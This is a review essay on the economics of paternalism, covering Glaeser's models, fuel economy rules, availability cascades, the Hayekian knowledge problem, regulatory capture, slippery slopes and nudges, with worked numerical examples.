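In Glaeser's models, officials and election winners decide either that everybody smokes or that nobody does. A real government that fails to ban cigarettes still leaves people free to avoid them. If the official with *π* = 0.4 could only ban smoking or stand aside, and citizens went on studying as before, the average loss would be 0.6 × 0.2 × 1.6, or about 0.19, compared with 0.32 without any official. A ban can't be a mistake here, because Glaeser assumes smoking is bad for everyone. The official could do harm only indirectly, for instance if people took the absence of a ban as a sign that cigarettes were safe and stopped checking.

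Glaeser acknowledges that he ignores mixed arrangements. His comparison fits a soda tax less well than a state pension fund that picks investments for all its members. It also leaves out the error that critics of paternalism usually fear, that officials will ban or tax something people are right to enjoy. But his assumption that everyone has the same costs and benefits favors the official.

Smoking is one of the better examples in support of paternalism. Americans smoked 2,768 cigarettes per person in 1963 and 1,320 in 2004. Glaeser counts the decline since the government began requiring health warnings in 1965 as a success, though he does not credit the warnings with all of it.

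### Biases written into rules

Viscusi and Gayer argue that agencies often build the public's biases into their rules instead of correcting them. Their main case is the American fuel economy standard for cars and light trucks of model years 2017 to 2025. The Department of Transportation estimated that the standard would cost $177 billion and bring $521 billion in benefits, but $440 billion of those benefits came from correcting buyers who supposedly undervalued their own future fuel savings. The other benefits came to $81 billion, less than half the cost.

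The agencies relied on an old finding that buyers of cars and appliances seem to pass up savings they would accept elsewhere. Viscusi and Gayer think there is only weak evidence that this is irrational. Someone who is about to move has good reason not to buy an expensive, efficient boiler. Engineers can also overestimate the savings. The economists Gilbert Metcalf and Kevin Hassett found that attic insulation returned less than engineers and manufacturers had promised, and once they allowed for the difference, homeowners' reluctance to buy it was no longer puzzling.

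According to Viscusi and Gayer, even the highest estimates of buyers' mistakes imply benefits much smaller than the agencies claimed. But the rule would pay for itself if only $96 billion of the claimed $440 billion were real, about 22 percent. Their criticism therefore casts doubt on the rule but doesn't prove it harmful.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issued the standard jointly with the department, had already addressed the same supposed mistakes with a gentler measure. In 2011 it required new cars to carry a label showing the yearly cost of fuel and the five-year difference in fuel costs from an average new vehicle. If the label worked, buyers would make fewer mistakes for the standard to correct. Yet the agency's analysis of the standard did not mention the label.

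The omission is striking, but its cause is uncertain. The analysts may have had tunnel vision. Viscusi and Gayer instead take the case as support for the view that regulators try to expand their authority, which would make it a problem of incentives.

Their examples about risk are closer to ordinary psychology. People tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. Viscusi and Gayer complain that the EPA gives a risk to one hypothetical person the same weight as a risk to a large existing population. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, criticized the agency for wanting a waste site clean enough for children to eat the dirt, although the site was an unoccupied swamp. The Food and Drug Administration gives more weight to the harm a new drug might do than to the good it might do for waiting patients.

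### How alarm spreads to officials

Officials can also adopt the public's errors. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this habit can produce an availability cascade. When people voice a fear, others hear about the danger more often and find it more plausible, so they voice it too. Some join in because they know little about the danger and assume their neighbors know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

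The longest example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old waterway where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In early 1978 the EPA confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but reported that the levels were not threatening and that the water was safe to drink. Newspapers kept printing frightening stories, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organized a petition and then a national campaign. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor, who was in a close race for reelection, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

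In 1980 a panel set up by the governor to review the scientific evidence endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made little difference. President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites and had spent or committed $13.6 billion on it by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that nobody had proved the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

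Cleaning up a company's waste isn't paternalism, but a scare about a food additive could spread in the same way. The case also fits Glaeser's argument less well than it first appears. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, the EPA's early assessment and the governor's panel were fairly accurate, but the state health commissioner responded to the outcry with a report that called the site a "time bomb," and the elected politicians gave way to the public too. The residents, whose children were at risk, had the strongest incentives to learn the truth, yet many still came to believe discredited studies. High stakes may not improve people's judgment when they don't trust those who have the data.

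Kuran and Sunstein would insulate civil servants better from sudden public demands, but they don't conclude that government should do less. They also point out that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

### What specialists can do

Blumenthal, in *Expert Paternalism* (2012), goes further in defending experts. He concedes that they have biases but gives several reasons to think they are less biased than the people they would correct. An expert who writes a rule about loans does not face the borrower's temptation, can use statistics that borrowers never see, and usually has to defend her conclusions to colleagues, which may reduce the influence of emotion. Experts also tend to be less biased within their own fields than outside them. Later experiments on officials help to test this last claim.

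Glaeser's incentive model can allow for this. If training halves the official's cost of learning, so that *K*′(*π*) = 0.5*π*, the official who cares half as much as the citizen also reaches 0.8. Halving the cost seems a modest assumption for a toxicologist studying a food additive, since most shoppers would first have to learn basic chemistry.

Blumenthal's examples of skilled experts include weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, but he admits that experts have trouble predicting human behavior. A toxicologist can say what an additive does to the liver, but a paternalist also has to predict what people will eat instead and whether they will be better off by their own standards. Thomas, on the other side of the debate, similarly thinks the evidence shows that policymakers do better than other people only within a narrow range of expertise.

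Thomas also cites biases that the economist Slaviša Tasić considers especially relevant to regulators. They include acting too much in the face of risk and exaggerating the importance of whatever factor one is studying. A specialist's career may encourage both. For example, someone who has studied sodium for twenty years is unlikely to consider salt a minor issue.

Blumenthal could reply that agencies have procedures for catching such mistakes. The fuel economy standard is a discouraging example, because the agencies had specialists, data and a formal analysis, and still left their own fuel economy label out of it. But unlike drivers choosing a truck, the agencies published their reasoning, so Viscusi and Gayer could find the $440 billion figure and dispute it.

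Thomas's strongest point is that a published mistake may still take years to correct. Consumers err separately and can change their minds, while an official's error affects everyone until somebody repeals the rule. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of choosing wrongly, and those who do correct the mistake after a year. The expected total is 200 person-years of living with a mistake. If an official with a 10% chance of error chooses for all of them, and a bad rule lasts three years, the expected total is 300. If the agency could repeal a bad rule after one year, the total would be 100, and people would do better to let the official choose.

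## The argument that planners cannot know individual tastes

Critics of paternalism argue that even an official with no biases or interests of her own could not get the local and personal facts she would need to improve on people's own choices. This argument, known as the knowledge problem, began as an objection to socialism.

### From factories to diets

In the 1930s and 1940s, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued with socialists who believed that a central planner who knew every resource, technology and taste could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no planner could know all that. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, meaning general rules that hold everywhere, but producers also rely on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, the manager of a steelworks knows that her second furnace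 wastes fuel and that her best foreman is about to quit, while an economist may know only the average cost of making steel.

Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the person who has it can't easily put it into words. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, give the example of a manager with a rough sense of how far she could raise output in a hurry and what that would do to morale. She couldn't report this to a ministry even if she wanted to. She can still act on what she knows in a market, because when a metal becomes scarce its price rises, and she cuts back on it as far as makes sense in her own plant.

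Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, used this argument against behavioral paternalists. Psychologists know about biases in general, but to help a particular person, a paternalist also has to know what that person wants, what tempts them and what they already do about it. Rizzo and Whitman argue that without those facts, better theory can directly help the person only as advice.

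Mistakes in personal choices can take longer to discover than mistakes in running a factory. A manager who misjudges her furnace loses money within months and can correct the mistake, while a worker who saves too little may not find out until he retires. He still knows his circumstances better than any official does, but he has had less chance to learn from his mistakes.

### What a planner would have to find out

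Rizzo and Whitman's first list of the knowledge planners would need had six parts. The list in *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, a chapter of their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2019), has seven.

The most basic thing a planner needs to know is people's true preferences, or what they would choose with full information, unlimited brainpower and perfect willpower. Suppose a man considers $100 in two years worth $90 in one year, but $100 in one year worth only $80 today. Offered $100 in two years or $85 in one, he picks the $100. A year later he would change his mind and take the $85. Behavioral economists treat such reversals as irrational. But a planner could make him consistent by making him either patient both times or impatient both times, and the reversal doesn't reveal which he would want.

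Advocates can answer that regret reveals what people truly want. Sometimes it does, but Rizzo and Whitman cite research by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan in which consumers regretted having been too farsighted. They also distrust what people say about themselves, because someone can say "I want to save more" without giving up any spending. Barnes (2024) is more hopeful, arguing in *Repudiated Preferences* that policymakers don't need a complete account of what someone truly wants if they can identify preferences that the person disowns. A planner could then help a smoker who rejects his own craving without knowing his other goals. This requires much less knowledge, but the planner still has to tell this smoker from one who is content to smoke.

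The planner must also know how strong each bias is. The right soda tax, for example, depends on how much of the later harm drinkers overlook. Economists' estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary so widely that Rizzo and Whitman doubt anyone could set such a tax accurately.

People also correct their own biases. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a worker who keeps stopping at a bar on payday and spending much of his wages on drink. He starts taking another route home and asks his employer to pay him by bank deposit. He might still show weak willpower in a laboratory test, though he has already dealt with much of the problem. Other people talk decisions over with family and friends, which tends to reduce bias. Outsiders can also mistake self-control for a lack of it. In a debate with Sunstein (2021), Rizzo described a woman who eats junk food on weekends. She may be breaking her diet,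 or the weekends may make the diet bearable.

Rizzo and Whitman accept that the worker's own remedy may be inadequate, but they think the only way for an outsider to find out is to offer him other techniques and see whether he takes one. Their argument supports voluntary schemes such as Save More Tomorrow and counts against taxing his beer.

A policy that changes one behavior may prompt another that counteracts it. According to Rizzo, after eight years, people whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a retirement plan offset 40 percent more of their savings with loans and withdrawals than people who had signed up themselves. He and Whitman also suggest that people who switch from sugary to diet soda may make up the calories elsewhere. But such compensation defeats a policy only if it is complete, since someone who drinks 150 fewer calories and eats 100 more still consumes 50 fewer.

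Their worry about self-control over time rests on weaker evidence. They treat self-control as something that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse, so outside help could leave people needing more help. They cite a 2007 experiment by Matthew Gailliot and colleagues, in which people who practiced self-control for two weeks then had more of it in an unrelated area. The experiment didn't show that self-control weakens when a government taxes soda. Psychologists have also since disputed the theory behind this research. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a test by 23 laboratories of the related claim that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The effect was close to zero, though that test concerned fatigue over minutes, so it doesn't refute a result about practice over weeks.

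Biases can also interact. Suppose a night course requires effort that a student values at 70 now and will bring her a benefit of 100 later. Present bias leads her to count only 60 percent of later benefits, so she would value the course at 60 and skip it. But she is also overconfident and expects a benefit of 130, which she counts as 78, so she enrolls. A planner who corrected only her overconfidence would make her drop a course she ought to take. Rizzo and Whitman note that paternalists sometimes use such interactions deliberately, as when they put frightening pictures on cigarette packs to make up for weak willpower. To choose the right strength for such a measure, they would have to know the size of each bias and how the biases combine.

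### How much people differ

The last item on the list is how people differ in everything above. The main evidence is Stango and Zinman's *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020), which tested more than 800 American adults for 17 biases, twice, three years apart. The median person showed 10 of the 17. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated, so a planner couldn't simply infer people's biases from their schooling.

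The same research is partly encouraging for planners, because biases come in clusters. The published version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (Stango and Zinman 2023), condensed 20 measures of biases and attitudes to risk and time into four underlying factors, a more manageable number than the 175 or so biases that Rizzo and Whitman counted on Wikipedia.

People can even have opposite biases. Someone with future bias plans to enjoy her money next month, then puts the treat off again when the month comes. Rizzo and Whitman report that 29 percent of the sample was present-biased over money and 37 percent future-biased, but those figures come from an earlier survey of the same panel by Barcellos and Carvalho, which Stango and Zinman cite for comparison. Stango and Zinman's own figures were 26 and 36 percent.

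Participants divided 100 hypothetical tokens between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Those who put more into the sooner sum when it was due today than when it was due in five weeks counted as present-biased. Participants also said whether they would rather have a delicious snack or a healthier one, both for today and for five weeks later. For food, 15 percent were present-biased, choosing the treat for today and the healthy snack for later, and 7 percent did the reverse.

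### When the average is enough

A simple model shows how these differences affect the results of a uniform policy. Each person has a bias *b* of +1 for present bias, −1 for future bias and 0 for neither. The policy pushes everyone toward the future by the same amount *t*, and each person's loss is (*b* − *t*)²/2. The shares below are the survey's figures for money, but the sizes of the biases are assumed. In this example, a planner who has read that people are impatient sets *t* at 0.5.

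| | Share of people | Loss with no policy | Loss at *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 29% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| No bias | 34% | 0 | 0.125 |
| Future-biased | 37% | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Average | | 0.33 | about 0.50 |

The policy helps the people it was meant for, but it raises the average loss by half.

In the same model, a planner choosing a uniform correction needs to know only the average bias, *m*, and not each person's. A correction of size *t* changes the average loss by *t*²/2 − *tm*, which is lowest when *t* = *m*. Even a rough estimate of *m* can be enough, because any correction between zero and 2*m* reduces the average loss. If 80 percent of a town were present-biased and 10 percent future-biased, *m* would be 0.7, and a uniform correction of that size would cut the average loss by more than half, from 0.45 to about 0.21, even though the townspeople's biases differ.

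So Rizzo and Whitman ask for too much when they say that a planner must know the entire distribution of biases to judge whether a policy beats inaction. Under this loss function, variation among people limits how much good a uniform policy can do, but it doesn't make the policy harmful.

With the money figures, though, *m* is −0.08. The best policy would push people slightly toward spending and reduce the average loss only from 0.33 to 0.327. Real biases are also mostly smaller than the model assumes. When Stango and Zinman counted only deviations of more than 20 percentage points, 3 percent of people were present-biased and 5 percent future-biased. The median person had no bias over money.

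Even the average is hard to estimate. Stango and Zinman mention one study that classified more than half its sample as present-biased and 26 percent as future-biased. If the first figure is 50 percent, the best correction becomes 0.24, and a planner who chose 0.5 would do almost no net harm. In their own data on food, the average is +0.08. But when Barcellos and Carvalho asked a similar question with a delay of one week, 6 percent were present-biased and 9 percent future-biased, so the average was −0.03, and a planner can't rely on it if its sign changes with the wording of the survey.

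The model also assumes that everyone responds equally to the policy. If people instead respond with different strengths *r*, each person's loss becomes (*b* − *rt*)²/2, and the best *t* is the average of *rb* divided by the average of *r*². The planner must then also know whether biased people respond more than others. A reminder that moves only the present-biased is harmless to everyone else, but a tax that mostly deters people who were already careful can do damage even if the planner has the average bias right. Correcting each person separately would avoid this difficulty, and some people hope AI systems will do so, but a tax law usually sets one rate for everybody.

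### Learning from people who choose well

Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, agrees that planners know little about other people's lives and may find biases where there are none. He proposes that they study what people choose under conditions that help them choose well, instead of relying on their own ideas of what is good for people. His five questions ask what people choose when irrelevant features of the presentation don't affect them, when they are well informed, when they have to make an active choice, when they are free of a particular bias, such as present bias, and when they are paying attention to everything that matters.

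An example shows how the first question could settle a default. Suppose 50 percent of employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 80 percent stay when they have to opt out. If nobody deliberately goes against the default, 50 percent want the plan under either rule, 20 percent refuse it under either rule, and 30 percent follow the default. Of the 70 percent who choose consistently, five in seven want the plan. If the other 30 percent have similar preferences, most of them would want it too, and the company should enroll people automatically. It can reach this conclusion without deciding how much its workers ought to save.

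Sunstein's longest example is the fuel economy standard that Viscusi and Gayer criticized, whose expected benefits were mostly buyers' own savings on fuel. He argues that if buyers passed up those savings because they weren't thinking about fuel, a mandate might give them roughly the cars that informed and attentive buyers would choose. He accepts that a fuel tax reduces gasoline use far more cheaply. But because a mandate could also save inattentive drivers money, he thinks its net benefits might exceed those of a carbon tax.

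He reports evidence on both sides. Several studies found that buyers adjust their choice of car when gas prices change, so they seem to think about fuel. The economists Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave car buyers clear information about fuel costs and quizzed them to check that they understood it, but the buyers still chose much the same cars. On the other side, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues studied a correction in 2012, when two manufacturers admitted they had overstated the mileage of some models. Prices fell by only 15 to 38 cents for each extra dollar of expected fuel costs. Other researchers found people buying standard cars when a hybrid would have saved them money and the standard car had no obvious advantage.

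### Whether the method assumes its answer

Rizzo and Whitman reply that Sunstein has repeated the socialists' mistake. When his method has to deal with differences between people, he writes, "But suppose that there is no such heterogeneity." In the pension example, the better default depends on whether the 30 percent who follow the default resemble the rest. They may have lower incomes and more pressing uses for the money. If only a third of them would want the plan on reflection, an opt-in plan is the better default, and the company would have been wrong to rely on the choices of the other 70 percent.

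They make the same objection to the question about informed people. Those who know most about finance tend to be richer and better educated, and richer people have more reason to save. A low-paid worker who learned as much about finance might still prefer to spend the money now. The other questions fail, in their view, because each corrects for only one or two faults. An active choice, for example, removes inertia but not overconfidence.

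These are good reasons to be careful with the method, but they don't show that it can't work. The company could ask a random sample of the employees who kept the default to make an active choice after a short explanation. Their answers would still have some bias, but they would be better evidence than unreturned forms or the personnel department's guesses.

The car studies are harder to interpret. Rizzo and Whitman think the obvious reading of Allcott and Knittel's result is that buyers cared more about legroom, styling and acceleration than about fuel. Allcott and Knittel acknowledge that the buyers may have distrusted the information or forgotten it by the time they bought a car.

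Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein’s behavioral economics?*, offers a similar defense of the buyers in Gillingham's study. Besides the official mileage rating, a driver can consider her own experience, her friends' stories and her style of driving, and after the manufacturers' admission she had reason to doubt official ratings. If she gives the rating a weight of 30 percent in her estimate, a correction worth a dollar should change what she will pay by 30 cents. That would also explain why buyers respond to gas prices, which they see for themselves. But Sunstein, drawing on the policy scholar John Graham, suggests another explanation, that people understand familiar prices better than unfamiliar engines.

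Sugden adds that Sunstein has reversed Hayek's problem. Hayek thought that a person might be acting sensibly for reasons a planner couldn't see, whereas behavioral economists tend to assume that the person is acting foolishly for reasons only the planner can see. When a driver ignores a label, an observer who sees only the purchase can't tell which is happening.

Sunstein (2021), in *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, does not contest the charge that he had not addressed Rizzo and Whitman's list. He says he was sketching a possible Hayekian argument for fuel standards, and that the approach is not his own because he would put people's welfare above their choices, even well-informed ones. He dismisses Sugden's account of the car buyers as an "explainawaytion", the economist Matthew Rabin's term for clever excuses that rescue the assumption of rationality.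 He also thinks some errors are easy to recognize without a theory of the person's true preferences, as when a man buys an apple because he thinks it is an orange.

Rizzo and Whitman had already objected to such examples, including a story in which a man pays extra for one of two identical radios. They say the mistake is obvious only because the storyteller has stipulated that the man sees no difference between the radios.

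Sunstein is right that real errors can be this plain, but nobody needs to steer the man with the apple, because telling him what he is holding is enough. Inertia is a better example for paternalists. An employee who has forgotten to join the pension plan may keep forgetting after a reminder, and the company can still find out what he wants by asking him. The car buyers in Allcott and Knittel's experiment had heard the facts, passed a quiz and kept to their choices. A regulator who overrules them has to know that they chose out of bias rather than a taste for legroom, and the experiment didn't settle that.

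## The argument from political incentives, interest groups and capture

A regulator who knew exactly which car buyers were mistaken might still not write the rule that would help them. Her agency answers to politicians, and carmakers talk to those politicians more often than car buyers do. Economists use the term capture for the bending of a rule or agency toward the interests of those it regulates or of another organized group. The classic models, by George Stigler, Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, treat regulation as something politicians supply in return for support. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) summarizes these models as predicting that politicians set policy at the point where a further change would gain as many votes as it lost. The models explain little about how a lobbyist wins a regulator over.

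Small groups with large stakes do well in politics. Suppose a rule costs ten million soda drinkers $2 a year each and earns five dairy companies $2 million a year each. The drinkers lose $20 million and the companies gain $10 million, so the rule does more harm than good. It may still pass, because each company can afford a lobbyist and no drinker will spend an afternoon fighting over $2.

### From a finding to a rule

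Behavioral economists found that many workers never get round to joining a pension plan. Several groups, each with its own reasons, have to take up that finding before it becomes a law about defaults.

Voters suffer almost no consequences for being wrong about pension law, and many of them expect the law to bind other people. Schubert cites a survey by Pedersen and colleagues in which people who said they had above-average self-control were more likely than others to support paternalistic policies, so they don't seem to have wanted help with their own weaknesses. Other researchers found that people object to a nudge more when they dislike its goal or the politicians behind it, so a clever but unfair method may escape notice if the goal is popular.

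A politician who backs the default can take credit this year, while any harm, such as unpaid credit card balances, comes to light after the election. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a series of posts on Rizzo and Whitman's book, Caplan asks readers to imagine a politician saying that people are hurting themselves, but that help would be expensive and probably wouldn't work, so the government should do nothing. Nudges are especially tempting because, as Schubert points out, officials can often introduce them by executive order, without bargaining for legislators' votes.

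Agencies have an incentive to find work for themselves. Rizzo and Whitman ask how likely Britain's Behavioural Insights Team was to find no uses for behavioral research, given that this "nudge unit" was set up to find them. Their question is fair, but the uses may still have been good.

Firms care most about a policy's details, such as the default contribution rate in a retirement plan. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers who each earn $40,000. It starts enrolling them automatically at 3 percent of pay, and membership rises from 49 to 86 percent, as in Madrian and Shea's study. The 370 new members contribute $444,000 a year. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, it pays another $222,000, and the fund manager receives $666,000 a year in new money. At a yearly fee of 0.5 percent, that money earns the manager $3,330 in the first year and about $33,000 in the tenth, even if the investments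 don't grow. A 6 percent default would double all these sums if everyone stayed. The manager therefore has a reason to lobby for a high default and the employer for a low one, and neither reason depends on how much the workers ought to save.

Moral campaigners and firms often want the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle's example is Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers because it closed the legal bars. In Cato Unbound, Whitman worries that behavioral economists will play the Baptists' role by supplying a respectable argument for rules that financial companies want because of the fees. A ban on gifts to officials wouldn't stop such an alliance, because the campaigners are sincere.

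### Who gained from a savings default and a weight threshold

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 gave American employers incentives to enroll workers automatically. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) explain in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that until the 1980s most companies had offered pensions that paid a predictable amount. Employers then found that they could save money and shed risk by switching to plans in which workers save and invest for themselves. A large financial industry now manages those plans and has a strong incentive to keep them. TIAA, which runs many academics' retirement accounts, has a research institute that funds studies of how to prepare people better for retirement. Almost all of these look for ways to raise saving within the existing plans.

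This is stronger evidence about who gained than about who lobbied. Chater and Loewenstein report relatively little active lobbying against a return to traditional pensions, and suspect that the industry would fight the idea if it became popular. They may be right, but one would also expect little lobbying if no capture had occurred.

Workers gained less than advocates had hoped. David Laibson, an economist who once championed such measures, concluded in 2020 that automatic enrollment and automatic increases in contributions had done little for retirement saving. Loans and withdrawals offset part of the gain, and employers often set the default contribution low, as the employer in the example would have wanted.

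In the health case, the World Health Organization (WHO), followed by the US National Institutes of Health, lowered the body mass index (weight relative to height) at which people are officially labeled overweight. The change added more than 35 million Americans to those classed as overweight or obese overnight. In a passage quoted in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Rizzo and Whitman report that the International Obesity Task Force oversaw the drafting of the WHO's report. The task force's main funders were Hoffmann-La Roche and Abbott, which made the weight-loss drugs Xenical and Meridia and stood to gain if insurers covered more patients.

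Rizzo and Whitman rightly call their view of the motive "an educated guess". The funding gave the companies an opportunity to influence the experts, but the experts may have drawn the same line without it. Drafts that changed after a company objected would be better evidence.

There is some evidence that the American food pyramid was changed after experts drafted it. Luise Light, a nutritionist who worked on it, compared the experts' unpublished version with the one the government issued. In the government's version, the recommended servings of fresh fruit and vegetables had fallen from 5–9 to 2–3, and those of whole-grain breads and cereals had risen from 3–4 to 6–11. White-flour baked goods had moved from the peak, for foods to eat sparingly, to the base. This is one participant's account, but it describes specific changes that the experts did not make.

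### Why soft paternalism may be easier to abuse

Glaeser generally considers soft paternalism less damaging than hard paternalism, but he thinks governments can abuse the soft kind more easily. He mainly has in mind campaigns that change beliefs, such as warnings about smoking.

Glaeser borrows one argument from Loewenstein and the economist Ted O'Donoghue, who compare a campaign that makes smokers feel worse about smoking to a tax that raises no revenue. Suppose 80 people go on smoking whatever the government does. Taxing each of them $200 a year raises $16,000 for the government to spend on something useful. A campaign that makes each of them feel $200 worse about smoking does the same harm but raises no money. Glaeser doesn't accept that the campaigns merely told smokers the truth, because surveys suggest that most people overestimate the risks of smoking.

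Health campaigns are also hard to monitor. Anyone can look up the rate of a cigarette tax, and a legislature can cap it, but it would be hard to write a law limiting how frightening a poster may be. Voters' opposition is a weaker check on campaigns than on taxes. Smokers vote against politicians who tax them, whereas a successful campaign turns its audience against smoking and so wins votes for the politician who led it.

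A campaign to change people's behavior can also lead others to despise those who don't change. Glaeser's harshest example is President Reagan's talk of "welfare queens". A paternalist could have defended it as encouragement to work, but it also led fortunate people to think of the poor as cheats.

Most of these complaints don't apply to defaults. A 3 percent contribution rate is as easy to look up as a tax rate, and it doesn't shame anyone. Schubert's worry fits defaults better, because people often don't notice that a default is influencing them and so are unlikely to protest.

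Glaeser's last concern is that a government skilled at persuasion will use that skill to stay in power. For example, a campaign to encourage saving could warn people about inflation and hint that the opposition would cause it. He cites a real case in which the US Department of Education paid part of its publicity money for a school reform to Armstrong Williams, a columnist who regularly praised the president's devotion to education.

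### How far officials would go for their party

Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, measured a related temptation in five experiments with politicians and members of the public. In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about proposals, in an imaginary government, that would weaken the minority party. One proposal would replace the bipartisan committee that draws voting districts with one appointed entirely by the governor. Some participants learned that their own party would benefit, while others didn't know which party would.

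When people knew that their own party would benefit, support for the proposals rose by about 17 points on a 100-point scale among local officials, 12 among state legislators and 11 among the public. On this measure, politicians were no more principled than other people. But even when their party stood to gain, the legislators were slightly opposed on average, with a score of 46, while the public's average was 56. The comparison is rough because the public judged four proposals and the legislators judged only two of them.

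In the other two experiments, participants chose between pairs of imagined outcomes of the 2024 elections. Local officials were 57 percentage points more likely to choose an outcome if their party won the presidency and Congress, and 20 points less likely if their state banned all the other party's candidates. The public was 34 points more likely and 8 points less likely, respectively. Changes in their own salaries had little effect on the officials' choices, perhaps because many of them earn little from office, whereas a 20 percent pay cut made the public 25 points less likely to choose an outcome. If the officials' responses are typical of politicians, a rule against bribes would fail to address much of what motivates politicians.

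Only 3.7 percent of the local officials invited to the first survey completed it, and only 5.4 percent of state legislators responded to theirs. In the election pairs, the alternative to a total ban was usually a milder undemocratic law, and participants may have expected a court to overturn the ban anyway. The experiments also had nothing to do with paternalism, so it is only an inference that a politician who would redraw districts to help his party might well time a savings campaign to help it too.

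### Slippery slopes

Rizzo and Whitman argue that soft measures make harder ones more likely, but they don't say the harder ones are inevitable. In their 2007 article *Paternalist Slopes*, they name five ways soft measures can lead to harder ones.

- **Altered economic incentives.** If the government pays for the results of unhealthy living, people may take less care of themselves, which gives officials a reason to regulate how they live.
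- **Enforcement needs.** If shoppers avoid a soda tax by driving to the next town, officials may ask for a wider tax.
- **Deference to perceived authority.** Voters hear that science has shown a preference to be irrational and stop asking how.
- **Bias toward simple principles.** "Help people who contradict their own goals" turns into "stop people from eating badly".
- **Reframing of the status quo.** Once everyone is used to a rule, it looks like the hands-off option, and a stricter rule becomes the moderate one.

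Whitman illustrates the last of these with cameras. Buyers split about evenly between a cheap model and a medium one, but many more choose the medium one once the shop adds an expensive model. Similarly, a ban on smoking in airplanes once seemed a reasonable compromise, and later a ban on smoking in bars seemed like one too.

Slippery slopes are more likely when there is no obvious place to stop. Nobody knows when impatience becomes excessive, so nobody can say when a savings requirement is too high. Sunstein and Thaler make the stopping point even less clear by measuring freedom by how difficult or expensive it is to choose otherwise. By that standard, even a motorcycle helmet law leaves riders a choice, since they can pay the fine.

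In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein reply that governments should adopt the good policies and "pour sand on the slope" to prevent the bad ones. Rizzo and Whitman answer that the politicians who adopt the first policy may be out of office when the second one comes up. Whitman wants governments to count the risk that a nudge leads to a worse policy as a cost, but he doesn't treat it as decisive. If a nudge brings a benefit *B*, and a later policy would do harm *H*, and the nudge raises the chance of that policy from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then the nudge is worth adopting only if *B* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*H*. For example, suppose a pension default is worth $10 million, and a compulsory plan with no exit would do $100 million of harm. If the default raises the chance of the compulsory plan from 20 to 25 percent, the risk costs $5 million and the default is still worthwhile, but at 35 percent the risk costs $15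 million, which is more than the default is worth.

Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but some policies have a long enough history to examine. Cigarettes are one of Glaeser's examples of escalation. The Surgeon General's report came out in 1964, and Congress required health warnings in 1965 and 1969. Tobacco taxes changed little at first, but as more people came to think smoking was dangerous, legislatures and courts taxed, fined and restricted it more. This fits the theory, but smoke also harms bystanders, and a ban in bars can be meant to protect the staff, which is not paternalism. Glaeser's other example is the temperance movement, which began with persuasion and ended in Prohibition, which the country later repealed.

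Other hard measures have failed more quickly. Denmark introduced a tax on fatty foods in 2011 and revoked it by 2013. New York City's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, tried to ban sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces, but a court finally rejected the rule in 2014. Both measures were very unpopular, and their failure suggests that public opposition can stop a slide, as one would expect from Glaeser's own point about hard paternalism.

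Retirement saving has followed part of the path Whitman predicted in 2010. He expected compulsory automatic enrollment with an opt-out to become normal, then automatic increases with an opt-out, and eventually a plan that nobody could leave. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new American workplace savings plans to enroll workers automatically and to raise their contributions each year until contributions reach at least 10 percent of pay. Workers can still opt out. Whitman was right about the direction, but Thaler had designed a scheme of automatic increases himself, so the law hasn't yet gone beyond what the early advocates would have accepted.

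Rizzo and Whitman note that a persuasive warning of escalation can prevent it. That is true, but it makes their theory hard to test, since they can count escalation as evidence for the theory and credit the warning when none occurs.

### Nudges as a substitute for taxes

Chater and Loewenstein, who spent years designing and testing nudges, make the opposite charge. They now think that work helped companies avoid taxes and regulation. They call a focus on individual behavior the "i-frame" and a focus on the rules and institutions around people the "s-frame". They argue that companies promote the i-frame in public while lobbying over the s-frame, which companies know is more powerful.

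Chater and Loewenstein's clearest examples concern pollution. The oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, with a calculator that nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Beverage and packaging companies founded and funded the Keep America Beautiful campaign, whose best-known advertisement used the line "People start pollution. People can stop it." Meanwhile, industry lobbied against bans on plastic bags. After San Jose, California, banned them, the number in its storm drains fell by 89 percent. But by their count, only two states had banned the bags, while ten had forbidden their cities to do so. They see the same pattern in the food industry, which talks about personal responsibility for obesity and lobbies over food laws.

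Some experiments suggest that nudges reduce support for stronger policies, though they don't show that a nudge has ever prevented a law. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax after hearing about a default that would enroll households in green energy. Support for the tax rose when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report what they did to save energy were less supportive of a carbon tax afterward. A review of many such studies found that environmentally friendly actions reduce support for policy, but only slightly.

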